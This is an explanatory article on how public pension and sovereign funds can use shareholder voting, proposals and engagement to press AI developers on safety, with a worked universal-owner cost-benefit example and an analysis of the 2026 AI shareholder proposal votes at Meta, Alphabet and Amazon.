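# Shareholder voting and stewardship by public funds on AI safety

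## Shareholder rights and the public funds that hold AI shares

A public fund is an investment fund that a state owns, or that trustees run for public employees or citizens. Examples include Norway's oil fund and the pension funds of California's civil servants and New York City's teachers, police and firefighters. Such funds own shares in most of the listed companies that build advanced AI or make the chips for it, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. AI developers that joined the stock market in 2026 include xAI, as part of its parent company SpaceX, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

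Shares carry votes and some other rights. An investor's use of these rights is usually called stewardship, which covers voting, talking to companies, filing proposals and making public statements. Some investors and public officials now want public funds to use these rights to press AI companies on safety.

### What a share gives its owner

In the United States, most shareholder rights come from the law of the state where a company is incorporated, which for most large companies is Delaware. Gensler (2022), who then chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, named two of these rights in *Statement On Proposed Amendments To Rule 14a-8*: electing directors and making proposals for other shareholders to consider.

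Electing directors matters most, because the board hires and dismisses the chief executive. The board's own nominees are usually the only candidates, so a dissatisfied investor can do little more than vote against them. At many large companies, a director who loses such a vote must offer to resign, and the other directors decide whether to accept.

Shareholders also vote on executives' pay, though in the United States that vote is only advisory. They can question management at the annual meeting. They can also sue in their own name if the company misled them or denied them a right, or on the company's behalf if directors failed in their duties to it.

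Large investors usually vote by proxy instead of attending meetings in person. Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund for the central bank, voted on 75,757 resolutions at 6,899 meetings in the first half of 2026 (NBIM, *The investments*, 2026). More than two thirds of companies hold their annual meetings between April and June, so a proposal on AI competes for attention with tens of thousands of other items in the same months.

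In a company with dual-class shares, some shares, usually the founders', carry many more votes than those sold to the public. A founder with such shares can outvote all the other owners while holding a small part of the company's capital, as at Meta.

### One proposal, from filing to result

Before each annual meeting, a US company sends its shareholders a voting card and a proxy statement listing the items for a vote. Under the SEC's Rule 14a-8, whose first version dates from 1942, the company must include a qualifying shareholder's proposal in the proxy statement, so the shareholder doesn't have to pay to prepare and distribute separate materials. A shareholder can qualify with as little as $2,000 of stock held for three years. The proposal and its supporting argument can total up to 500 words and must normally reach the company about four months before the anniversary of the previous year's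 proxy statement.

The company can then print the proposal, negotiate with the proponent for its withdrawal, or leave it out on one of 13 substantive grounds. One ground is that the proposal concerns the company's "ordinary business". Another is that a proposal on the same subject won less than 5 percent of the vote the last time, a threshold that rises to 15 and then 25 percent after further votes.

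A proposal from the New York City Employees' Retirement System to AT&T took the third route. The fund wanted AT&T to disclose its EEO-1 data, the breakdown of a workforce by race, sex and job category that US employers report to the federal government. AT&T excluded the proposal as ordinary business.

In earlier years AT&T would probably have asked the SEC's staff for a no-action letter first. Such a letter gives the SEC's nonbinding view on whether a company may omit a proposal (Ballotpedia, 2026). But the staff stopped answering most of these requests in November 2025. According to the law firm Baker Botts, a company still had to notify the SEC and the proponent at least 80 days before filing its final proxy statement, but the staff generally no longer assessed its reasons for omitting the proposal.

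With only the courts left, the New York fund sued on 17 February 2026, and Jones Day's *Shareholder Proposal Litigation Increases Following the SEC's Revised Rule 14a-8 Process* lists the case as settled. The law firm counted five such suits in one month, compared with fewer than 30 in the previous 50 years. Unlike a pension system of New York's size, many smaller proponents cannot afford a federal lawsuit.

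When a proposal reaches the ballot, the company prints its text, normally with a statement from the board urging a vote against it. Investors send in their votes over the following weeks, the proponent speaks for a few minutes at the meeting, and the company publishes the count within four business days.

Even if a shareholder proposal wins a majority, the board can usually decline to act on it, because Delaware law gives directors the power to manage the company and shareholders cannot give them orders on business matters. Proponents therefore word their proposals as requests. Shareholders can pass binding changes to a company's bylaws, but they cannot use a bylaw to make the board's business decisions. A majority vote puts pressure on directors through embarrassment and through the next election, when those who ignored it face the same voters.

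Paul Atkins, the SEC's current chair, argues that if Delaware law provides no proper basis for non-binding shareholder proposals, the federal rule should not force companies to print them. SHARE, an investor group that opposes him, replies that his complaint about proposals distracting from real business is an old one from corporate lobbyists, but this doesn't address his legal argument. If he is right, though, shareholders could propose very little, because a binding proposal would invade the board's powers and a non-binding one would have no standing.

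The SEC has since moved to end shareholders' federal right to have their proposals put on the company ballot. In August 2026 its staff stopped issuing the "no objection" letters that companies could still obtain after November 2025, according to Skadden's *SEC Staff Withdraws From the Shareholder Proposal Process* (2026). On 16 September the commission proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8. In its fact sheet, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), the SEC argues that the rule exceeds its statutory authority and has held back the development of state law. The public has 60 days from the proposal's official publication to comment.

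If the SEC adopts the change, whether a company must include a shareholder proposal in its proxy materials will depend on state law and the company's charter or bylaws. Where these give no such right, a proponent could still raise a proposal at the meeting, but would generally have to distribute its own materials to win votes. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule* describes a second change, nearly as important, that would let a company use the proxies it receives to vote on a proposal that isn't on its proxy card. It could do so even against a proponent who had campaigned for votes, unless the shareholder giving the proxy ticked a box to forbid it.

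### How investors escalate

Most investors who want to put pressure on a company start with private dialogue, though no law requires that order. Dialogue takes few resources and lets management concede without public embarrassment. NBIM held 2,058 meetings with companies in the first half of 2026 and raised topics such as governance and sustainability at 43 percent of them. It asked most often about capital management, climate change and human capital. Outsiders rarely learn what concessions these meetings produce.

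A public letter loses a fund more goodwill. Mark Levine, the New York City comptroller, who oversees the city's pension funds, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urging him to pause the company's stock market debut until it had addressed key safety and security issues (Daily Sabah, *Anthropic asked to delay IPO over AI security concerns*). Anthropic went ahead with the listing on 19 November 2026.

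After sending a letter, an investor can file a formal proposal, which puts the matter before every other shareholder. Often the threat of a proposal is enough, and the company agrees to part of the request in return for a withdrawal. The SEC's proposing release lists this bargaining power among the rule's faults, but it is most of the rule's value to an investor with 1 percent of a company.

Next, an investor can vote against directors, typically the chair or the members of the committee responsible for the problem. This targets individual directors and, unlike a proposal, needs nobody's permission to reach the ballot. The most expensive version is to nominate rival candidates and campaign for them.

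A fund's last step is to sell its shares, which investors call exit, as opposed to voice. Selling ends the fund's influence because a former shareholder has no vote. In slides for its half-year results, Norges Bank Investment Management (2026) listed ownership dialogue, voting and "risk-based divestments" as its responses to ethical concerns about companies. It also warned that shareholder rights are weakening globally and reported a 50 percent fall in sustainability proposals.

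### The funds and what they own

Norway's fund, formally the Government Pension Fund Global, invests the state's oil and gas revenue abroad. It was worth 22,683 billion kroner, about $2.3 trillion, at the end of June 2026, and 22,014 billion kroner by the end of September. It owns an average of 1.5 percent of every listed company, which makes it the world's largest single investor.

Technology made up 32.2 percent of the Norwegian fund's equities at mid-2026, up from about 20 percent five years earlier. The finance ministry ties the fund to a market index, so its AI holdings grew as AI companies became a larger part of the index. Trond Grande, NBIM's deputy chief executive, told Observer that the concentration is "a feature of the market, not a position we've taken". The mandate also makes it harder for the fund to sell these holdings, because it limits how far the fund may stray from the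 index. Norges Bank has warned that the fund's size severely limits how fast it could sell in a crisis.

American state and city pension funds are smaller and more numerous. The largest, the California Public Employees' Retirement System (CalPERS), had $635.4 billion in total assets at the end of June 2026, according to its *Trust Level Review* (2026). About 38 percent of that was in shares of listed companies, with a little under half of those shares held in index portfolios and the rest actively managed.

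The table compares some of its large AI-related positions with Norway's. The Norwegian figures for Nvidia, Alphabet and Microsoft come from a Reuters report, Business Today's *Norway Wealth Fund Posts Record US$184 Billion Profit In First Half* (2026). The others deserve a little more caution because they come from a website that compiles regulatory filings, in Equibles' *Norges Bank* and Equibles' *California Public Employees Retirement System*.

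| Company | Norway's fund | CalPERS, 31 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $62 billion (June 2026) | $11.9 billion |
| Alphabet | $50 billion (June 2026) | $4.2 billion (Class A shares only) |
| Microsoft | $35 billion (June 2026) | $8.1 billion |
| Amazon | $32.9 billion (December 2025) | $4.5 billion |
| Broadcom (a maker of AI chips) | $24.3 billion (December 2025) | $4.1 billion |
| Meta | $22.2 billion (December 2025) | $3.2 billion |

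These holdings are worth large sums, but they are too small a share of each company for any public fund to carry a vote alone. Norway's $62 billion stake in Nvidia is 1.28 percent of the company, or about one vote in eighty. It holds 1.17 percent of Alphabet and 1.27 percent of Microsoft, and it held only 0.05 percent of SpaceX at the end of June.

Small funds hold the same companies for the same reason. Maine's state pension system buys the whole market in proportion to each company's market value, so MainePERS's *Holdings and Market Value* shows Nvidia, Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon as its five largest holdings at mid-2026. New York City's funds, with $330 billion, had only about $7 million in Anthropic before the company went public. They track the Russell 3000, a broad index of US companies, and the comptroller's office expected them to become long-term owners automatically once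 Anthropic joined the index.

At least 18 US public pension funds, including CalPERS, already held Anthropic indirectly, according to a count by the Equable Institute, a pensions research group, cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s record IPO nets huge windfall for L.A. investors* (2026). The pension funds had invested in private funds that bought the shares, and the managers of such private funds normally decide how to vote.

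The state investors of the Gulf and Singapore came to AI by a different route. They chose particular developers and bought in privately, before any stock market listing:

- MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, holds stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, as Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reported. The sovereign fund Mubadala and the AI group G42 launched it in 2024, and the UAE's national security adviser chairs it. Varghese (2026), in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, put its gain on Anthropic at about $20 billion.
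- The Qatar Investment Authority, which manages more than $580 billion, joined three successive Anthropic funding rounds from September 2025, according to Darasha, in *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. It has also invested in xAI.
- GIC, one of Singapore's sovereign funds, put more than $4.5 billion into Anthropic over three rounds. Chong, in *‘IPO and beyond’*, gave the stake's value as about $15 billion at the listing price.

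Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund has a link as well, through HUMAIN, an AI company it backs, which invested in xAI.

A sovereign fund that invests directly in an AI company probably has better access to management than an index fund does. GIC says it has introduced Anthropic's executives to business leaders and helped the company expand abroad. Such a fund also has more reason to stay on good terms with management, and its influence can cause political concern. Anthropic at first refused Gulf money on national security and moral grounds. At a company that is still private, such as OpenAI, an investor's rights depend largely on the terms it negotiated, and it cannot use Rule 14a-8 to put a proposal on the ballot.

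### What a fund can ask for

Requests on AI safety fall into three groups, and they differ a good deal in how other shareholders receive them.

**Disclosure** means asking a company to publish something, such as how it tests models before release or what incidents it has had. **Governance changes** alter who makes decisions and who is accountable for them, for example through a board committee for AI risk, an independent chair, or one vote for every share. **Limits on development or deployment** include a promise not to release a model until it passes certain safety tests, or a pause in training. Levine's letter to Anthropic came close to this last group, but he wanted to delay the sale of shares rather than a model.

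Votes on other subjects in 2026 give a rough idea of how AI safety proposals might fare. *2026 Shareholder Proposal Trends* (Patterson, Harrison and Kalb, 2026) covers votes at the roughly 3,000 companies in the Russell 3000 during the first half of the year. Only governance proposals passed. Among social proposals, requests to disclose political spending or lobbying did best, and several won 40 to 50 percent of the vote. The New York State Common Retirement Fund, a public pension fund, sponsored some of the best-supported requests. Proposals asking for emissions figures or plans aligned with the Paris climate agreement won 30 to 45 percent. More prescriptive environmental proposals at companies that already met market expectations often won a percentage in the teens or low twenties.

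The governance proposals that passed concerned shareholders' own rights, such as annual elections for all directors or the power to call a special meeting, so their success gives only limited reason for optimism about AI proposals. Patterson and colleagues discuss AI among the social proposals, even where the request is for board oversight, and no social proposal passed. Other investors may likewise treat a request for an AI committee as a social cause. A fund that asks for a limit on development faces the most difficulty, because it should also expect the company to call the matter ordinary business. AT&T refused a request for data alone on that ground.

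## The universal-owner argument, worked for Norway's fund

Norway's fund holds shares in about 7,100 companies in more than 50 countries, according to Dagens PS (2026). When one of those companies harms other businesses, the fund probably owns part of those businesses too. This is the basis of the universal-owner argument, the main financial reason for a public fund to press an AI company on safety even when safety lowers that company's profits.

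### Where the argument comes from

The term "universal owner" entered debates on corporate governance in the 1990s, according to Gordon's *Systematic Stewardship* (2022). Robert Monks and Nell Minow argued in *Watching the Watchers* (1996) that pension funds could care about pollution and retraining workers, concerns that the owner of a single company would reject as costs that make the company less competitive. James Hawley and Andrew Williams went further in *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism* (2000) and gave universal owners a large role in shaping public policy.

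Economists call a cost that a business imposes on others an externality. In *Externalities and the Common Owner*, Condon (2021) argues that an investor whose returns track the whole market should curb an externality if its share of the cost of doing so is smaller than its share of the benefit across its portfolio.

Condon's example is BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager. She supposes that it forces Exxon and Chevron to cut their emissions by 40 percent, and that both share prices fall by 20 percent, which loses BlackRock $6.3 billion. She runs a standard model of climate and the economy with and without the cut, adds up the difference in damage over 100 years, and discounts it at 7 percent. BlackRock avoids $9.7 billion of damage to its portfolio, so it should push for the cut even though both oil companies would be worse off. Gordon points out that the example is fragile because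 other producers might pump the oil instead.

Gordon bases his own version on risk. Portfolio theory separates risk that affects one company, which an investor can diversify away, from "systematic" risk, which affects the whole market. If Burger King improves its operations, it mostly takes customers from McDonald's, and an index fund that owns both gains little. Gordon concludes that such a fund should instead spend its effort on systematic risks, among which he names climate change, financial instability and, more tentatively, social instability.

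He accepts that no single oil company could set off an economy-wide shock. But a big bank can, as Lehman Brothers did, so he thinks a diversified fund may be right to oppose an activist investor who wants a big bank to take more risk. His examples do not include AI, but if an accident at a single AI developer could damage the whole economy, the developer probably resembles the bank more than the oil company.

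### The worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative and do not describe a real company or safety measure.

Suppose an AI company could test each model for several more months before release, but doing so would lower its market value by $20 billion. Norway's fund owns 1 percent of the company, so it would lose $200 million.

Suppose also that a serious AI accident would cut the value of all the fund's equities by 10 percent. The fund has about $1.6 trillion in equities, so the accident would cost it $160 billion. The extra testing pays for the fund if:

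reduction in the accident's probability × $160 billion > $200 million

The reduction in the chance of an accident must therefore exceed 0.125 percentage points. A drop from 1 percent to 0.85 percent would be enough.

Suppose a shareholder's whole wealth is in the AI company, which is worth $2 trillion and would not survive the accident. The testing costs 1 percent of the company's value, so this shareholder wants it only if it lowers the probability of an accident by more than 1 percentage point. If the reduction is between 0.125 and 1 percentage points, the fund should want the testing, but a founder who owns little else should not.

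The fund's size hardly affects the threshold. Maine's pension system would have much the same threshold if it held the same shares in the same proportions, because its cost and its saving would both be smaller by about the same factor.

Fisch (2020), commenting on Gordon's paper, asked whether investors are already paid for bearing systematic risk. That is a fair question about Gordon's argument, but it has less force here because the benefit in this example is a smaller expected loss rather than a less volatile return.

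### Changing the assumptions

| Assumption | Cost to the fund | Loss from the accident | Required fall in probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $200 million | $160 billion | 0.125 |
| Fund owns 1.25 percent, close to its stakes in Nvidia and Microsoft | $250 million | $160 billion | 0.16 |
| Measure costs the company $200 billion | $2 billion | $160 billion | 1.25 |
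| Accident cuts equities by 1 percent | $200 million | $16 billion | 1.25 |
| Accident cuts equities by 53 percent | $200 million | $848 billion | 0.024 |

The threshold varies about fiftyfold across these rows, and none of the assumptions is absurd, so someone who already favors or opposes a measure can find assumptions that support their position.

The fall in probability is the hardest figure to estimate. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, and an investor cannot observe whether an audit cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. The fall also cannot be larger than the starting risk. If the chance of the accident was below 1 in 800 to begin with, even a measure that removed the risk entirely would not be worth its cost on the original figures.

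**The fund's vote may not change the result**, because its stakes are too small to tip most ballots. It should still vote the same way, since a vote without effect brings neither the measure's cost nor its saving. But the low chance of success limits how much the fund should spend on a campaign. Suppose a measure lowers the accident's probability by 0.25 points, which is worth $400 million to the fund against a cost of $200 million. If a campaign has a 1 percent chance of persuading the company, the fund should spend at most $2 million on it. Where a founder controls the votes, the chance of winning a ballot may be close to zero, which leaves only private persuasion.

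**Other owners free-ride.** The fund would pay for its campaign alone, but it owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares, so nearly all the benefit to shareholders would go to others. Every large investor would prefer that someone else run the campaign. Coffee warns in *The Coming Shift in Shareholder Activism* that campaigns against systematic risk could stay "headless" for this reason, with many willing supporters and no leader.

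Condon replies that large investors hold similar portfolios and therefore have reason to form coalitions. By 2019, 360 investors with a combined $34 trillion had joined Climate Action 100+, which presses companies to cut emissions. Andrus and Simpson, in *Externalities and the Common Owner*, describe their employer, CalPERS, as the initiative's convener and co-founder, so at least one public fund was prepared to lead.

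Gordon prefers a cheaper approach he calls "rational reticence", in which the diversified fund waits for specialist activists to file proposals and then votes for the good ones. This works only while somebody files them. If the SEC rescinds Rule 14a-8, a reticent fund could have far fewer proposals to support.

**Competitors may not follow.** Condon's oil example has the same weakness. If one developer delays a model and its customers move to a less careful rival, the rival may cause the accident instead. A fund that also owns shares in the rival recovers part of its $200 million but doesn't get the safety it paid for. So a standard that several developers accept is probably worth far more to the fund than a concession from one.

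### What a fall in AI shares would cost

A universal owner also pays for too much caution, because anything that slows AI could lower the value of its technology shares.

Norges Bank Investment Management's *Stress testing* estimates how several bad scenarios would affect the fund's portfolio as it stood at the end of 2025. In the "AI correction", heavy spending on AI fails to raise productivity, investors cut their forecasts of company earnings and demand a higher return for holding shares, and the damage spreads to other markets. Equities fall by 53 percent, bonds gain 10 percent because central banks cut interest rates, and the whole fund loses 35 percent, or 7,439 billion kroner. A repeat of the 2008 financial crisis would cost the fund about 30 percent.

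The 2024 version of the scenario produced a loss of only 18 percent. Norges Bank's *Geopolitical risk and concentration risk in the equity index* (2026), a letter to the finance ministry, notes that the market became even more concentrated between the two tests.

Neither figure is a forecast, and safety rules do not contribute to the crash in the 2025 test. But IO&C's *NBIM stratospheric returns won't last forever* lists regulatory intervention among the possible causes of the crash in the 2024 version, along with technological setbacks and supply shortages. Strict limits on AI development could well count as regulatory intervention.

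In the worked example, a 53 percent fall would cost the fund $848 billion in equities, more than five times the assumed cost of the accident. If the safety measure raised the probability of such a crash by just 0.024 percentage points, its expected cost to the fund would double. Extra testing at one company seems unlikely to do that, but an industry-wide pause in training might. On portfolio grounds alone, a fund could therefore vote for the testing and oppose the pause without contradicting itself.

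However, a serious accident could itself cause the crash, because governments would probably restrict AI afterwards and investors would reconsider what AI companies are worth. The fund would then lose 53 percent of the value of its equities rather than 10 percent, and the required reduction in probability would shrink to 0.024 points. So heavy AI holdings strengthen the case for measures that prevent accidents cheaply, but weaken the case for those that slow the whole industry.

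The published stress tests do not show how much an AI accident would cost. The other three scenarios for 2025 are a fragmented world economy, a regional debt crisis and extreme weather, and none starts with an AI accident. Norges Bank Investment Management says it leaves out some catastrophic events because they are so unlikely.

Selling AI shares would give the fund little protection from an accident that damaged the whole economy. Gordon says the same about selling oil shares to escape climate change. The fund's ten largest holdings make up a quarter of its equities, and Nicolai Tangen, NBIM's chief executive, told the newspaper Handelsblatt that they are essentially all technology companies facing the same risks, as Dagens PS reported. Norges Bank nevertheless advised against a cap on any company or sector and said that the fund must accept the concentration.

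A fund that cannot divest has more reason to try to influence companies. But Norges Bank wrote that it is more important than before for others to see the fund as a financial investor, at a time when governments treat AI as a matter of national rivalry. An open campaign against American AI companies could weaken that perception, and the $200 million in the example does not account for this political risk.

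Other large investors have similar exposure. *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026) cites a survey of 800 institutions managing over $17 trillion, in which 96 percent said they were actively investing in AI-related opportunities and 75 percent expected a profound rise in productivity within ten years. These institutions would probably want strong evidence before supporting anything that delays those gains.

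### Tallarita's limits

Tallarita's *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (2023) makes the most detailed case against relying on universal owners. "Portfolio primacy" is his term for maximizing the value of a whole portfolio even at the expense of some companies in it. He tests the idea on index funds and climate change, and some of his criticisms apply to AI better than others.

One problem is that outside shareholders may be unable to influence many companies. Tallarita examined 253 oil, gas and coal companies in a broad global index. By index weight, two thirds of the group consisted of companies whose insiders owned more than 5 percent of the shares, which he considers enough to frustrate outside shareholders. Public shareholders have no vote at all in private companies, including OpenAI. Among public AI companies, Meta has a controlling founder, but Microsoft and Nvidia have no controlling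 owner.

Another objection is that the benefits may be far off. Tallarita calculates what an investor that owns 1 percent of the world economy would pay in 2023 for a trillion-dollar benefit to the market in 2150. It would pay about $809 million at a discount rate of 2 percent a year, but only about $2 million at 7 percent, which is closer to the rates typical of stock markets. This objection is much weaker for AI if the danger is near. If the same benefit were ten years away, the investor would pay about $8.2 billion at 2 percent and $5.1 billion at 7 percent.

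He also finds a conflict of interest within asset managers. BlackRock runs many funds, and some hold so much oil stock that they would lose from a climate measure that helped the market as a whole. This conflict hardly applies to Norway, which has one fund with one owner. Condon makes the same point about pension funds, whose members all depend on a single portfolio.

Finally, Tallarita worries that citizens who trust investors to deal with a problem may stop supporting the laws that would fix it. The columnist Matt Levine answered that if policymakers won't act on climate change, BlackRock will probably do something anyway. Tallarita agrees that lawmakers have been slow but doesn't accept that as a reason to rely on investors.

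A fund can at least avoid making the political problem worse. In *Will Systematic Stewardship Save the Planet?*, Goshen and Hamdani (2025) think universal owners are ill-equipped to steer companies toward efficient climate solutions but could help legislation along by checking that companies' lobbying matches their environmental pledges. A fund could likewise ask whether an AI developer that promises safety is lobbying against safety laws. Answering would be a small burden for the company, and the fund could ask without estimating the probability of an accident.

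### Harms that share prices miss

The worked example measures an accident only by its effect on share value, so a death counts only insofar as it reduces work and spending at listed companies. Tallarita estimates that India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have 52 percent of the world's people but produce only 8 percent of the revenue of the companies in BlackRock's 30 largest exchange-traded funds. An AI-assisted epidemic confined to those regions could kill millions and do modest damage to a portfolio like that.

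The fund's calculation would understate the harm even more if AI killed everyone. It would count only the loss of $1.6 trillion in equities, or about $200 for each person alive. Adding every other investor's listed shares would raise this to roughly $13,000 a person, which is still less than most people would say their lives are worth.

Loss of political control might not show up in the fund's returns at all. If a government or a company used AI to seize power, the businesses it protected could become more profitable. AI that replaced workers could also raise profits while wages fell. Gordon might count some of this as social instability, but he admits that the people behind a fund have interests beyond their portfolios, and that the rich own most shares.

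Share prices also leave out some benefits, such as the value to patients of a medical model that extra testing delays. It is hard to say whether the omitted harms or the omitted benefits are larger for moderate accidents, but the harms are surely much larger for the worst ones, so a fund that considers only the value of its portfolio would support too little caution.

### Whether managers and directors would act

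The people who run the fund may not pursue a measure even if it is good for the portfolio. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst argued in *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (2019) that index fund managers have weak incentives to engage seriously with companies, because a manager pays the full cost while the gains go to the whole market, including competitors. Bebchuk and Hirst expect managers to spend too little on stewardship and to defer to company executives.

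Universal Asset Owners (2026), a research site that drafts its articles with AI assistance, extends the objection to any very diversified holder of AI shares. It also gives the reply that an incentive to do too little does not prove that every owner does too little, and that NBIM and some Canadian and Dutch pension funds plainly do more than most. Part of the objection does not apply to NBIM, because it does not compete with other fund managers on fees. But its leaders answer to politicians, and could expect more blame for a public quarrel with an American technology company than credit for preventing an accident.

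Whether or not the law lets trustees reason this way, company directors are another obstacle. Kahan and Rock (2023) argue that corporate law focuses on the single firm, and that investors who press a company to sacrifice its own value for the sake of their portfolios could create serious liability risks. Gordon (2023) replies that portfolio investors' preferences already shape how public companies are run, and that other shareholders know this when they buy.

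A Delaware court has since refused to make directors serve the interests of diversified owners (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities*, 2024). The judge did outline ways for a company to adopt such a duty voluntarily. A fund therefore does better to argue that a safety measure is good for the AI company itself, where it can honestly say so. Condon suspects that climate investors already make this kind of argument to hide their aim of protecting their wider portfolios.

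### Applying the theory to AI

Investor groups have begun to describe AI in universal-owner terms. SHARE's *Investor Briefing on Responsible AI* (2026) separates risks to individual companies from risks that spread across sectors or regions. The investor network PRI calls AI governance a system-level issue and complains that investors were largely absent from the United Nations dialogue on it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026) draws on six roundtables with 62 institutional investors and on 60 interviews. The researchers did this work because they thought the field had paid little attention to what investors could do.

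Alex Friedman, a former finance chief of the Gates Foundation, proposes a more ambitious plan in *How Many AI Regulators Has the Pope?* (2026), a commentary reprinted by Nepal News. He argues that a calamity anywhere would cause losses everywhere for the largest funds. He wants sovereign funds, public pension funds and endowments to form a "capital compact" that gives money only to companies and asset managers that meet set standards of AI oversight. Companies in high-risk fields would have to pass independent safety audits.

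Friedman distinguishes this from climate coalitions that he thinks failed because their pledges seemed to cost investors money. But AI safety can cost money too, and he doesn't estimate how much. His sanction would also suit Norway's fund poorly, because the fund's mandate keeps it close to an index and its purchases of existing shares give companies no new cash.

His proposal for data is more promising. Members would collect risk information from their portfolios and send it to a neutral nonprofit, which would publish benchmarks. He takes the model from American insurers, who set up a joint office in 1971 to pool their records of losses. Without as many losses to pool, AI investors would have to start with smaller incidents and near misses, but these records could still give a fund some basis for the probability that the worked example had to assume.

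## AI proposals at Meta, Alphabet and Amazon

Shareholders have rejected every AI proposal at Meta, Alphabet and Amazon. Average support at the three companies fell from 21.4 percent in 2024 to 9.8 percent in 2025 and 7.6 percent in 2026, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). Glass Lewis is a proxy adviser, a firm that researches ballots and recommends votes to investors.

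These averages understate outside shareholders' support for the proposals at Meta and Alphabet, where the founders hold most of the votes. But the 2026 AI proposals would have lost even without the founders' votes. None of them addressed the most serious dangers of AI.

### What the proposals asked for

In 2026, the number of AI proposals at the three companies reached double digits for the first time. The ten proposals listed below received average support of 7.6 percent, the same as Glass Lewis's figure.

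| Company | Request | Support in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Report on meeting climate commitments as data centers grow | 18.4% |
| Alphabet | Report on oversight of the data used to train AI | 12.3% |
| Meta | Report on oversight of the data used to train AI | 10.2% |
| Alphabet | Report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% |
| Alphabet | Report on meeting climate goals as data centers grow | 7.4% |
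| Meta | Report on meeting climate commitments as data centers grow | 6.9% |
| Meta | Assessment of how it uses people's chatbot conversations | 6.6% |
| Alphabet | AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | 3.7% |
| Alphabet | Report on water use in AI development | 1.5% |
| Amazon | A workers' advisory council on AI | 0.001% |

The training-data proposals came from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative advocacy group. They asked for an annual report on the risks of improperly using outside data to build AI, including risks to "public welfare", according to PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. Support hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, going from 9.9 to 10.2 percent at Meta and from 12.4 to 12.3 percent at Alphabet.

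At Amazon, the climate proposal asked how the company would keep its promises on greenhouse gases while building data centers that need far more electricity. *Vote Yes* (2026), a memo from the shareholder advocacy group As You Sow, urged investors to support it. The same request received 20.1 percent support in 2025 according to Glass Lewis, but 23.2 percent according to *amazon 2025 shareholder proposals* from ICCR, a coalition of mostly religious investors. The figures may differ because the two organizations count votes differently.

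According to PRI's *Board Oversight of Data Protection Assessment*, the chatbot proposal urged Meta's board to oversee an assessment of how the company collects text and voice conversations with its chatbots to personalize ads and other content, and how users can opt out.

No proposal on the three ballots directly addressed governments' use of cloud and AI services. The closest was probably a request that Alphabet report on gaps in how it governs the data of its users and cloud customers. It won 6.0 percent of the vote, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), a data vendor's analysis. *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Zepralka, Perry and colleagues, 2026) mentions proposals on military and dual-use AI in the US market as a whole.

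The proposal for an advisory council at Amazon got a strangely low share of the vote, about 0.001 percent, while even the least popular proposal at Alphabet got 0.16 percent. Quartr's *Amazon (AMZN) AGM 2026 summary* (2026) lists the council among five proposals that shareholders presented at the meeting. Perhaps a shareholder raised it from the floor and most investors never had it on their voting cards. If so, the result shows almost nothing about what investors think of the idea. The other nine proposals averaged 8.5 percent.

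None of the ten proposals asked how a company tests its models for dangerous abilities, what would make it hold a model back, or whether it follows its own frontier safety framework, the document in which a developer sets out such tests and limits. The topics Glass Lewis describes for 2024 and 2025 include advertising, discrimination, deepfakes and the environment, but not catastrophic risk. The votes so far are therefore weak evidence of how investors would treat a proposal about catastrophic risk.

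### The 27 percent claim

Universal Asset Owners' *Meta's AGM and the ceiling of stewardship* (2026) reported much stronger support for the chatbot proposal, at roughly 27 percent. It called this a record for an AI proposal at Meta and concluded that support for such proposals is climbing.

Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), which gives the official count filed with the SEC, contradicts this. The chatbot proposal received 327.5 million votes in favor and 4,629.4 million against, or 6.6 percent support. A proposal for an annual vote on executive pay received 27.1 percent, and the brief probably confused the two.

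There is little sign that support is rising once the wrong figure is excluded. AI proposals at major US companies averaged 7.8 percent support in the first half of 2026, down from 10.4 percent a year earlier, according to *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus* (Mishra, 2026), a summary of research by ISS, the other large proxy adviser.

### Removing the founders' votes

Mark Zuckerberg controls 60.8 percent of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin control 52.9 percent at Alphabet. The founders own less than 20 percent of each company's economic value, but their special shares carry ten votes each.

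Companies with dual-class shares rarely publish results by share class, so outsiders have to estimate the independent vote, meaning the result without the founders. The simplest method assumes that every share votes and that the founders vote all of theirs against the proposal:

independent support = reported support ÷ (100% − founders' share of the votes)

Shareholders at Meta and Alphabet voted in 2026 on a proposal to give every share one vote. At Meta, it won 26.5 percent of the vote, which is about 68 percent of the 39.2 percent that Zuckerberg does not control. At Alphabet, it won 31.2 percent, or about 66 percent of the 47.1 percent held by outside shareholders. The proposal would have passed at both companies if only outside shareholders had voted.

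The assumption about the founders is fairly safe. At Meta, votes in favor and abstentions together came to less than 1.4 billion on every shareholder proposal, so Zuckerberg must have cast at least 2 billion of his 3.42 billion votes against each one, and he had no obvious reason to split his votes.

The assumption of full turnout is less realistic. Shareholders could have cast about 5.62 billion votes at Meta but cast only about 4.97 billion on each proposal. Since Zuckerberg voted, nearly all the missing votes belonged to other shareholders, and the formula in effect counts them as votes against.

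A better method subtracts the founders' votes from the actual count. *Meta AGM Results*, a personal newsletter on corporate governance, does this for Meta. The Alphabet figures in the last column below come from applying the same method to the vote totals in *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*, using its slightly lower figure of 52.7 percent for the founders.

| Proposal | Reported | Independent support, if everyone had voted | Independent support, from votes actually cast |
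|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per share, Meta | 26.5% | 68% | 85% |
| One vote per share, Alphabet | 31.2% | 66% | 79% |
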